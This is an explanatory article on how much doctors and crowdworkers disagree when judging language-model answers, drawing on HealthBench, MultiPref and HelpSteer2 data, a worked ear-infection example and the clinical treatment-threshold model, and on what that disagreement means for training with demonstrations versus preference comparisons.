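# Disagreement in human judgements of model responses, and what it means for training on examples and on comparisons

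## What are the training signals, and how is disagreement measured?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking one after another. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, most of which wasn't written to answer a question or request. To make the model a useful assistant, developers train it further on human judgements of its responses, meaning the text it produces when given a prompt.

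The people who supply these judgements range from crowdworkers to practising doctors, and they often disagree. The model learns from their judgements, so the training procedure handles the disagreement in some way, even if nobody designed it to. How it does so depends partly on the form of the judgement. A person can write an answer for the model to imitate, choose the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A common claim is that comparisons can capture the judgement of experts but good examples cannot.

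### A two-year-old with ear pain

Suppose a parent asks a model whether a two-year-old with ear pain and a mild fever needs antibiotics, and consider three possible answers:

- Answer A advises watching the child for two days.
- Answer B advises antibiotics now.
- Answer D (for "depends") first asks how high the fever is, whether both ears are affected and what the child's medical history is, then sets out what each reply would mean.

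The likely diagnosis is acute otitis media, an infection of the middle ear. American doctors work from an American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) guideline, *The Diagnosis and Management of Acute Otitis Media* (Lieberthal, Carroll and colleagues, 2013), which covers children from six months to twelve years. The guideline is still current. *Outpatient Clinical Care for Pediatric Populations*, a summary for clinicians from the CDC, the US public-health agency, refers readers to it for details. Guideline Central's *AAP Diagnosis and Management of Acute Otitis Media Guideline Summary*, last updated in May 2026, still lists it.

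For a child of 24 months or more whose illness is not severe, Lieberthal and colleagues tell the clinician either to prescribe antibiotics or to offer observation with close follow-up, and to decide jointly with the parents. They define "not severe" as mild ear pain for less than 48 hours and a temperature below 39 °C. Observation requires an arrangement for starting antibiotics if the child gets worse or fails to improve within 48 to 72 hours. So A and B are both defensible for this child, provided that someone has examined the ear. A clinician should not diagnose the infection unless there is fluid behind the eardrum, and a parent's message cannot establish that.

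The answers to some of D's questions could settle whether to give antibiotics. The guideline calls for them if the child has a fever of 39 °C or more, or pain that is worse than mild or has lasted two days, which would rule out A. According to the AAP's *AOM Symptom Severity and Treatment Options*, a one-page digest of the guideline, infection in both ears rules out waiting for a child of 6 to 23 months but makes no difference from 24 months on. This child turned two last week, so the answer about both ears no longer matters, though it would have decided the case a month earlier. The child's medical history matters because the guideline applies only to otherwise healthy children, which excludes those with an immune deficiency or a cochlear implant. A recent course of amoxicillin would affect only which antibiotic to give.

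A doctor can know all the relevant figures and still decide either way on antibiotics for a child's ear infection, because the stakes on both sides are small. *Antibiotic treatment of acute and recurrent otitis media in children* (Castelli Gattinara, Bergamini and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement by Italian medical societies, collects these figures. When the cause is a virus or one of the milder bacteria, over 80% of children recover within three days. For every 14 children who take antibiotics, one has an adverse event such as vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash that would not otherwise have happened. Mastoiditis, a dangerous infection of the bone behind the ear, follows 3.8 in 10,000 episodes without antibiotics and 1.8 in 10,000 with them.

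B is harder to defend outside the United States. In the UK, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, groups children by how likely they are to benefit from antibiotics. A mildly ill two-year-old without ear discharge is in the group least likely to benefit, for which the options are no prescription or a back-up prescription. Parents use the back-up prescription if symptoms do not start to improve within three days, or if they worsen rapidly or significantly at any time. Castelli Gattinara and colleagues also make a strong recommendation for waiting in children over 24 months, with exceptions for severe illness, other medical conditions and risk factors. A British doctor who marks B down and an American doctor who accepts it may each be following their own guideline.

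Doctors choose both. *Watchful Waiting for Children With Acute Otitis Media* (Jenkins, Hersh and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 140,579 visits for the infection in three American health systems. Doctors prescribed antibiotics immediately at 84.4% of visits and waited at 15.6%. The children were six months to 17 years old and the records did not show how severe each infection was, so we can't tell how often a doctor would choose B for this particular child. The 84.4% also doesn't show that B is the better answer. Only about 1% of children in either group needed a new antibiotic for the infection within two weeks, although doctors tended to wait in what looked like the milder cases, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

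### From a written answer to a trained model

Some prompts do have a single right answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He prints two such poems, from two models, and asks which is better and how anyone would tell. The ear-pain question lies between the two. It has more than one right answer, but an answer that told the parent to ignore a fever of 40 °C would be wrong by any standard.

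A *demonstration* is a prompt paired with an answer that a person has written or approved as a good one to imitate. If a paediatrician reads the parent's question and writes answer A, the question and A make one demonstration.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of the demonstrated answers. The training program feeds in the parent's question and the opening words of A, looks up the probability the model gave to the next word in A, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that word more likely. It does the same for every word of every demonstration. Developers hope that after thousands of demonstrations the model will answer new questions, such as one about a three-year-old with a sore throat, in a similar way.

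A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Instead of writing an answer, the paediatrician reads A and D side by side and marks D as better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert asks students whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to decide between a good example and a bad one. Pairs are appealing partly because deciding is often easier. A busy doctor might never think to write D, with its questions and branches, but might still recognise it at once as the better answer. Pairs are the most common kind of comparison, but *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025), also covers related formats, including ranked lists and verdicts that accept or reject an item.

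No panel of doctors can compare every answer a model might produce, so developers use the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer, including ones no doctor has seen. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers judges preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. This training normally assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). If most doctors chose D over A and A over B, the reward model might give D a 2, A a 1 and B a 0.5.

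*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model writes several answers to the parent's question, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. The doctors take no part in this stage and influence it only through the scores.

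*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The judges do the same work as for RLHF and produce the same kind of data.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is to give two people the same items and count how often their verdicts match. Suppose two doctors each read 100 answers to medical questions and mark every one as acceptable or not:

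| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First doctor rejects | 10 | 10 |

They give the same verdict on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so their *percentage agreement* is 80%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most of the answers were acceptable, and two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers.

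*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Each doctor accepted 80 answers out of 100 and rejected 20. Imagine that they had kept those rates and handed out their verdicts at random. Both would accept a given answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement that the doctors achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

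$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. At 0.375, the doctors' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The disagreement is also visible in the table, where at least one doctor rejected 30 of the answers but both rejected only 10. If they had been filtering out bad medical advice, they would have disagreed about most of the answers that either wanted to remove.

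Chance agreement depends on the task, so the same percentage agreement can mean different things. When judges must choose between two answers shown in random order, with no option of a tie, each judge picks the first answer about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the chance rate, and agreement on pairs is not directly comparable with agreement on accept-or-reject verdicts.

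Neither measure shows who was right, or whether anyone was wrong. Of the 20 answers that split the doctors, some may contain an error that one of them missed. Others may be like B, which one guideline allows and another does not. Both kinds of disagreement count the same in kappa, and they look the same in a training set that stores only the verdicts.

### The claim and its two parts

The claim is that a fixed set of good examples cannot capture expert judgement, whereas comparisons can. The argument for it starts from a real difficulty. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that nobody can specify precisely what people want from a model's outputs in a form that a computer could optimise, so preference data serve as a stand-in. If experts cannot fully state their standard, a set of answers that meet it might seem a poor substitute for watching the experts apply it.

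Preference pairs can record a disagreement that a single approved answer leaves out, but only if more than one person makes the comparison. Suppose ten paediatricians consider the parent's question, and seven think answer A is better than B while three think the opposite. A set of demonstrations with one approved answer per question will contain A, or perhaps B, but won't record the split. Ten preference pairs, one from each doctor, will record it exactly. If the developers had asked only one doctor to compare A with B, that pair would have recorded no more about the other nine doctors' views than the demonstration does. And if they had asked all ten to write an answer, the demonstrations might well have included both kinds of advice.

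The other part is how much of the disagreement training keeps. A reward model gives A one score and B another, so it has to represent all ten verdicts with two numbers. Lambert writes that modelling preferences, at best, "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function" (a scalar is a single number). Truong, Haupt and Koyejo list differences among judges as a key limitation of the simplifying assumption behind the standard models of comparison. RLHF then pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. A developer could start with comparisons that faithfully record seven doctors against three and finish with a model that gives every parent answer A, with no sign that the doctors disagreed.

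The word "fixed" also makes the claim less clear. Once people have finished judging, a set of preference pairs is as fixed as a set of demonstrations, and basic DPO trains only on that set. In RLHF, the model does write new answers during training, but a reward model trained on people's earlier comparisons scores them. So when a model trained with RLHF does better than one trained on demonstrations, the cause could be the comparisons or the practice on new answers, and an experiment supports the claim only if it separates the two.

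## How often do people disagree about a response, and about what?

Two doctors who check the same model answer against the same written criterion disagree a little more than a fifth of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, calculated this from grading data for HealthBench, a public test of how well language models answer health questions. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, but they have published their code.

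Each *case* in the data combines a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion. A doctor reads all three and records whether the answer meets the criterion. For the parent who asked about ear pain, a criterion might be "asks for missing facts that would change the advice" (an invented example). Answer D meets it because it opens with questions, but Answer B doesn't, because it recommends antibiotics straight away. In total, 186 doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. They decided that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

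Because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, that 22.5% is roughly the chance that two doctors differ, not the share of cases that divide the profession. If half of all doctors would pass an answer and half would fail it, two graders picked at random will still agree half the time, and the case will then look uncontroversial. If nine doctors in ten would pass the answer, two graders will split 18% of the time, and each split will look the same as one over an evenly contested answer. A tie has no majority, so the data rarely show which verdict most doctors would have given.

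Chance would account for much of the doctors' agreement. Two doctors who each passed 77% of cases at random would agree on 64.6% of them, whereas these doctors agreed on about 77.5%, so kappa is roughly 0.36. Doctors can agree more when the question is narrower. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.612 among ten doctors who marked answers as correct or incorrect. Low agreement can also occur when no language model is involved. Clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28 in field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas.

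Borgohain and Mariathas report how often doctors disagreed in seven groups of HealthBench cases, and all seven rates lie between 19% and 30%. Doctors disagreed least about hedging, meaning how an answer expresses uncertainty (19.2%), and most about context seeking, meaning whether the model should have asked for more information (30.0%). Context seeking is also what sets answer D apart from A and B. The medical specialty made little difference. The rate was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and none of the 300 pairs of specialties that Borgohain and Mariathas compared differed reliably.

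### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two doctors can disagree about an answer because one is generally stricter, because they see the case differently, or because one would have decided differently on another day. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors named each kind of variation. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, applied these names to 14 studies of doctors' decisions.

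- *Level noise* is variation that arises because some judges are stricter than others across all cases. Dr Shah fails more answers than Dr Cole, whatever the subject.
- *Pattern noise* is variation that arises because judges react differently to particular cases. Dr Cole is usually the more lenient of the two, but she once treated a child with mastoiditis, and she fails answers that advise waiting when a child has an ear infection.
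- *Occasion noise* is variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times. Dr Shah passes answer A on Monday morning and would have failed it late on Friday.

Kahneman's scheme counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but a developer would want to treat it differently from the rest. Occasion noise averages out as more verdicts come in. Dr Cole's reaction to ear infections does not, because further verdicts from her would only show it more clearly. Her reaction may also rest on experience that other doctors lack. Dlugos and colleagues define noise as unwanted variation, but it is an open question whether anyone should want to remove Dr Cole's caution.

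Level noise has a simpler remedy, which is to ask judges for comparisons instead of grades. A judge who is strict about answer A is just as strict about answer B, so the strictness doesn't affect which one they choose. The more of the disagreement is level noise, the greater this advantage of preference pairs over grades.

### How much depends on the doctor, the criterion and the case

To measure this, Borgohain and Mariathas turned each verdict into a number, 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The variance of these numbers, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.18. They then fitted a statistical model that treats each verdict as the sum of four parts: an overall average, an adjustment for the doctor, an adjustment for the criterion, and a remainder. The more the adjustments for doctors vary, the more a verdict depends on which doctor gave it, and the same is true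 for criteria.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The doctor's share, which corresponds to level noise, is tiny. Most of the doctors passed a similar proportion of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven doctors with the most unusual grading, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

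The criterion's share shows that some criteria are harder to meet than others. It doesn't measure disagreement, because two doctors can agree that most answers fail a demanding criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore separately analysed whether the doctors disagreed, and found that the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of that variance, depending on the method.

The remaining 81.8% belongs to the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as pattern noise and occasion noise combined, but this overstates the noise because their model doesn't adjust for the answer. When both doctors agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference is also counted in the remainder.

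The published figures allow a rough correction. When two doctors split on a case, one scores it 1 and the other 0, and the sample variance of those two scores is 0.5. When they agree, it is 0. They split on 22.5% of cases, so the average is 0.225 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11. About 60% of the total variance of 0.18 therefore comes from doctors judging the same case differently. The other 40% comes from differences between cases on which the doctors agreed.

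Level noise of 0.0043 is only about 4% of that 0.11, so nearly all of the disagreement depends on how a particular doctor saw a particular case, or on when the doctor saw it. A developer who switched from grades to comparisons to cancel out differences in doctors' strictness would gain very little on data like these. The gain might be larger with a finer scale, such as marks from one to five. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the yes-or-no format limited the variation they could observe.

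Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that would predict which cases doctors disagree on, and mostly failed to find any. Doctors disagreed slightly more on criteria that required a value judgement than on factual ones. They disagreed a good deal more when the prompt left out needed information, but even that explained only about 3% of the variation. Doctors seemed to disagree as often inside their own specialty as outside it, though this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases the doctor had graded.

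A predictor can also combine several features. One test gives it a case that split the doctors and a case that did not, and checks which it rates as more likely to split. Guessing gets this right half the time. A predictor that used the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and the number of graders was right 58% of the time, and one that used numerical summaries of the whole text did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work that reached 78% for photographs of the retina, but a developer who wanted to send only the contentious medical answers to extra doctors would have trouble identifying them in advance.

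### Why middling answers split doctors most

Doctors rarely split over very good answers but often split over middling ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of favourable verdicts. Doctors split on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. In the curve the researchers fitted, disagreement peaks at middling quality and falls on both sides.

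A middling answer lies close to the line between pass and fail, and doctors draw that line in slightly different places. Under the invented criterion about asking for missing facts, an answer might ask the parent how high the fever is but not how long the pain has lasted. One doctor gives credit for the question about fever, while another fails the answer because a two-day history of pain would have changed the advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, had two groups of doctors grade the same answers against the same criteria and reports a similar problem. Many of the difficult answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or how to follow up.

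Part of the peak follows from arithmetic, however. Suppose two doctors each grade an answer on ten criteria, giving 20 verdicts. If 19 verdicts are favourable, the doctors must have split on exactly one criterion. If ten are favourable, they could have split on all ten criteria. They could also have agreed that the answer meets five criteria and fails the other five, but a middling score leaves far more room for disagreement than a high one. Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement, so some relationship between the two was bound to appear.

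To reduce the overlap, they recalculated quality each time without the case whose disagreement they were trying to predict. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. The remaining relationship is weak, and they warn that a little overlap may remain. The evidence that doctors agree is also stronger for good answers than for bad ones. The lowest group includes every answer with a pass rate below half, so its 38.5% covers both hopeless and borderline answers. The claim that doctors agree about the hopeless ones therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

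Breast biopsies offer a check that avoids this circularity. A panel of three experts sorted 240 biopsies into four categories, and 115 American pathologists then each diagnosed 60 of them. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of readings for invasive cancer and 87% for clearly benign tissue, but only 48% for atypia, a category between benign and cancerous in which the cells look abnormal. The panel sorted the biopsies separately, so the pathologists' own disagreements could not have determined which ones counted as borderline. A middle category does have a built-in disadvantage, because pathologists can err in either direction, and 35% of the atypia readings were too mild while 17% were too severe.

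### Doctors who disagree with themselves

No doctor in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so we cannot use the data to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. In another medical study, 49 pathologists diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, then diagnosed the same 60 again at least nine months later.

| First diagnosis | Same pathologist, second reading | A different pathologist |
|---|---|---|
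| Invasive cancer | 92% agree | 89% agree |
| Carcinoma confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

In every row, the pathologists disagreed with their colleagues only somewhat more often than with their own earlier readings. For atypia, the rates were 57% and 47%. Most of the apparent differences of opinion between two pathologists would have occurred even if one of them had done both readings.

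Surgeons also change their minds about the same case. Dlugos and colleagues summarise a survey that put the same surgical situations to surgeons on two occasions. The 19 test cases were unclear, and on 12 of them at least a fifth of the responses changed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because on eight of the nine clear control cases, more than 95% of the responses agreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas use the atypia figure to guess that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their 81.8%. This is only a guess, because diagnosing a slide is a different task from checking a paragraph of advice against a criterion, and atypia is the hardest of the four categories. The amount of occasion noise affects what a developer should do with a split. If Dr Shah and Dr Cole differ because one of them was tired, the split contains no information about the answer, and a developer loses nothing by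 averaging it away. If they would differ in the same way every time, the split reflects something about how doctors think. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore put repeat grading at the top of their list of further work. It would cost little compared with collecting the original 60,896 verdicts, since a few hundred cases shown twice to the same doctors would give a first estimate.

### Everyday prompts

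Developers also collect crowdworkers' preferences between answers to prompts unrelated to medicine. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The public versions had contained only one combined verdict for each pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual verdicts from the datasets' creators and released them. For HelpSteer2 they also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the original release had left out, so anyone who had trained on that release had used data that understated how much people disagreed.

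The datasets record preferences differently. In MultiPref, four judges compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. A judge could prefer either answer, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five judges for each, who scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues worked out the preference from the gap between the scores, treating a gap of one point as slight and a larger gap as significant.

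Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as *diverging* if the judges disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which every judge had either called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On a smaller group, 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one judge significantly preferred one answer while another significantly preferred the other.

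They also report a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty is the square of the number of steps between two judges' ratings. On a five-point scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", judges one step apart get a penalty of 1, and judges at opposite ends, four steps apart, get a penalty of 16. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

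### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages below are shares of the diverging pairs.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
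| Length | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model writes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of them more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one model lists some and the other says there are none | 16% | 0% |
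| Capabilities | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one model says that it cannot work it out and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two ways of declining to accept the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked for an algorithm to solve a problem in number theory, one model names an unsuitable one | 14% | 24% |

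The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. The ear-pain question would fit at least two rows, because answer D is longer than answer A and the parent left out facts that D asks for. A judge who wanted a quick reply could easily disagree with one who wanted a careful reply.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that judges prefer longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Neither the prompt nor the verdict shows whether the person asking about the necklace was standing in a shop or planning an anniversary.

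The rows on safety and refusals differ sharply between the datasets, probably because of the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test whether models behave harmlessly, and such prompts invite refusals. The disagreements in a dataset depend on the prompts its creators chose as well as on who judged the responses.

Zhang and colleagues found errors in the models' answers, such as invented facts, that might explain the disagreement in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Such errors produce disagreement when one judge overlooks a mistake or thinks it less serious than another judge does. They conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want and few from mistakes by the judges.

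The first half of that conclusion is less well supported than it appears from the percentages. Zhang and colleagues identified the causes by examining the pairs after they had been judged, and two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format. If a judge clicked the wrong button while comparing the two necklace answers, the result would look like a disagreement about length. Repeat judgements by the same judge would help to distinguish a lasting preference from a lapse of attention, but Zhang and colleagues report none, so occasion noise is as hard to isolate here as in HealthBench. Identifying causes also requires judgement, and the three researchers' agreement on the full set of causes for a pair had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

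Still, lapses alone would not easily produce the pairs on which judges significantly preferred opposite answers, which make up more than a tenth of each dataset. It is also ordinary for a person to prefer brief answers or numbered lists. The list of causes is good evidence that reasonable people had something to disagree about in most of these pairs, but weaker evidence of how often that was why the judges disagreed.

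### Why the rates are not comparable

The disagreement rates of 22.5% for the doctors in HealthBench and 39% for the judges in MultiPref don't show that doctors agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. One reason is that most HealthBench cases had two graders, while every MultiPref pair had four, and adding judges raises the rate even if people's opinions stay the same. Suppose that on every item in a dataset, 80% of people would give one verdict and 20% the other. Two judges would split on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the items, and four would fail to be unanimous on 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59%.

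The tasks also differ. A HealthBench doctor decides whether an answer meets one stated criterion, and cannot record that the answer was too long or that a list would have been clearer. A crowdworker comparing two answers has to weigh everything at once, including style, which tops the list of causes of disagreement. Doctors who compared whole answers might disagree about style just as often as crowdworkers do.

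The two studies also define disagreement differently. Borgohain and Mariathas counted every split, while Zhang and colleagues excluded those in which nobody felt strongly. The kappas are also hard to compare, because the doctors' figure of about 0.36 weights all disagreements equally, while the crowdworkers' figures give more weight to larger disagreements.

The two everyday datasets also rank differently depending on how disagreement is defined. Preferences diverged more often in MultiPref (39%, against 24% in HelpSteer2), but strong preferences in opposite directions were more common in HelpSteer2 (15%, against 11% in MultiPref). Testing whether doctors agree more than crowdworkers would require asking both groups the same question about the same answers.

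## How can two competent doctors judge the same answer differently?

Two doctors can read the same answer carefully, make no mistake about the medicine and still judge it differently. The threshold model, a standard account of how doctors should decide on treatment, helps separate the possible reasons. It also explains why doctors who are equally unsure of a diagnosis may still agree on treatment.

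### The treatment threshold

Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published the basic rule in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The basic rule applies when a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, and no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from three quantities:

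- *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease.
- *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning how much better off that patient is with the treatment than without it.
- *H* is the harm of treating a healthy patient, meaning how much worse off that patient is with the treatment than without it.

A doctor who treats has a probability *p* of doing *B* worth of good and a probability 1 − *p* of doing *H* worth of harm. On average, treatment is worthwhile if

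$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, so the doctor should treat a patient with a 15% chance of being sick. If the ratio is three, the threshold is 0.25, and the doctor should not treat the same patient.

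Most ear infections clear up without treatment, so the rule needs some adapting. In the example below, a "sick" child is one whose infection needs antibiotics, and a "healthy" child is one who would recover just as quickly without them. *B* includes a shorter illness and a lower risk of mastoiditis, while *H* includes the side effects of antibiotics. The example also assumes that doctors approve an answer if it recommends what they would do.

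### Dr Cole and Dr Shah consider the ear pain

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each row describes a different way the two doctors might approach the parent's question about the two-year-old.

| | Dr Cole | Dr Shah | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Probability 0.15, threshold 0.10: treats | Probability 0.15, threshold 0.25: waits | They disagree |
| Missing context | Probability 0.30, threshold 0.10: treats | Probability 0.05, threshold 0.10: waits | They disagree |
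| Shared uncertainty | Probability 0.15, threshold 0.25: waits | Probability 0.15, threshold 0.25: waits | They agree |

The doctors can agree about every fact and still prefer different answers if their values differ. Both think there is a 15% chance that the child needs antibiotics. Dr Cole, who once treated a child with mastoiditis, puts the ratio of benefit to harm at nine. In units of *H*, she calculates the expected benefit of treatment as 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and the expected harm as 0.85, so she prefers answer B. Dr Shah puts the ratio at three, which lowers the expected benefit to 0.45. This is less than the expected harm, which is still 0.85, so Dr Shah prefers answer A.

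When context is missing, two doctors who weigh benefit and harm identically can still disagree because they fill the gap with different assumptions. The parent didn't mention how long the ear had hurt. Dr Cole assumes three days and puts the probability at 0.30, while Dr Shah assumes the pain began this morning and puts it at 0.05. If they share a threshold between those two numbers, they will reach different verdicts, though asking the parent one question could end the disagreement. The doctors may not notice that they are making assumptions, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record them.

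When the doctors share the same uncertainty, both wait and both approve answer A. Neither knows whether this child is one of the 15 in 100 who need antibiotics, but that doesn't make them disagree. A doctor can be unsure of the diagnosis and still be sure what to do. At a probability of 0.50, the diagnosis is most uncertain, yet Dr Cole and Dr Shah would both treat, whichever of the two thresholds they used.

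Different values therefore matter only for some patients. With thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25, both doctors wait if the probability is below 0.10, both treat if it is above 0.25, and they disagree only in between. A lasting difference in values can look like pattern noise because it affects only particular cases. This may be one reason the doctors in HealthBench differed so little in overall strictness.

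Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of ordering a test, which gives the doctor two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and, between the two, order the test and act on the result. Answer D does something similar by asking questions. Asking a parent about a fever takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing over a wide range of probabilities if the reply could change the decision.

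### Do real doctors have different thresholds?

Pauker and Kassirer offered their rule as advice. Other researchers have since used it to explain what doctors actually do. For example, *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses it to explain decisions about sending patients to a specialist.

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested the rule on 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians. Before describing any patient, they asked participants to estimate the benefit and harm of treating pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The ratio of benefit to harm had a median of 3 and ranged from 0.6 to 25, which correspond to thresholds of 0.63 and 0.04. The ratio depends both on a doctor's values and on how well the doctor believes the treatment works.

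The participants then read descriptions of particular patients, each giving a 50% probability of an embolism and figures for benefit and harm. When the benefit was large relative to the harm, all 41 would treat. When it was much smaller, 16 would treat and 25 would not, although the calculated threshold was still below 50%. Everyone had the same probability and figures, so missing context is an unlikely explanation for that split. Across all the descriptions, the rule matched the responses better when it included the regret a doctor expects to feel after a wrong decision. Dr Cole's memory of mastoiditis could have this kind of effect. The sample was small, though, and Djulbegovic and colleagues call for larger studies.

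Differences in values alone can change a threshold greatly. *The threshold model revisited* gives the example of a drug that prevents blood clots from recurring but can cause bleeding. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot. Some consider the two equally bad, while others would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot. If the drug's effects are held constant, patients who consider the two equally bad should take it if their risk of another clot is above 5.9%, while those who consider a clot 22 times as bad should take it if their risk is above 0.3%.

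These values are the patient's, not the doctor's. The American guideline on ear infections likewise tells clinicians to decide jointly with the parents. If a parent's message leaves out how they feel about a few more days of pain or a bout of diarrhoea, a doctor grading the answer has to guess or use their own view. Some disagreements about values therefore also come from missing context.

### Missing information in HealthBench

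If the threshold model describes how doctors judge answers, they should disagree more often when a prompt leaves out information, but not necessarily when the only uncertainty is one that no doctor could resolve. HealthBench can be used to check this, because physicians separately agreed on labels for the type of uncertainty in some of its prompts. *Reducible uncertainty* is uncertainty that more information would remove, as when the user omits a fact or words the question ambiguously. *Irreducible uncertainty* remains when all the available facts are known, because the medicine itself is ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement on 8,526 cases whose prompts had these labels.

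| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Doctors split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

As expected, doctors split about twice as often when information was missing, and no more often than usual when the uncertainty was irreducible. Irreducible uncertainty could still have a small effect, since the margin of error means the true rate of splits in those cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 16%. Another set of labels supports the result for missing information, with doctors splitting on 35.3% of cases where the prompt gave too little context and 25.8% where it gave enough.

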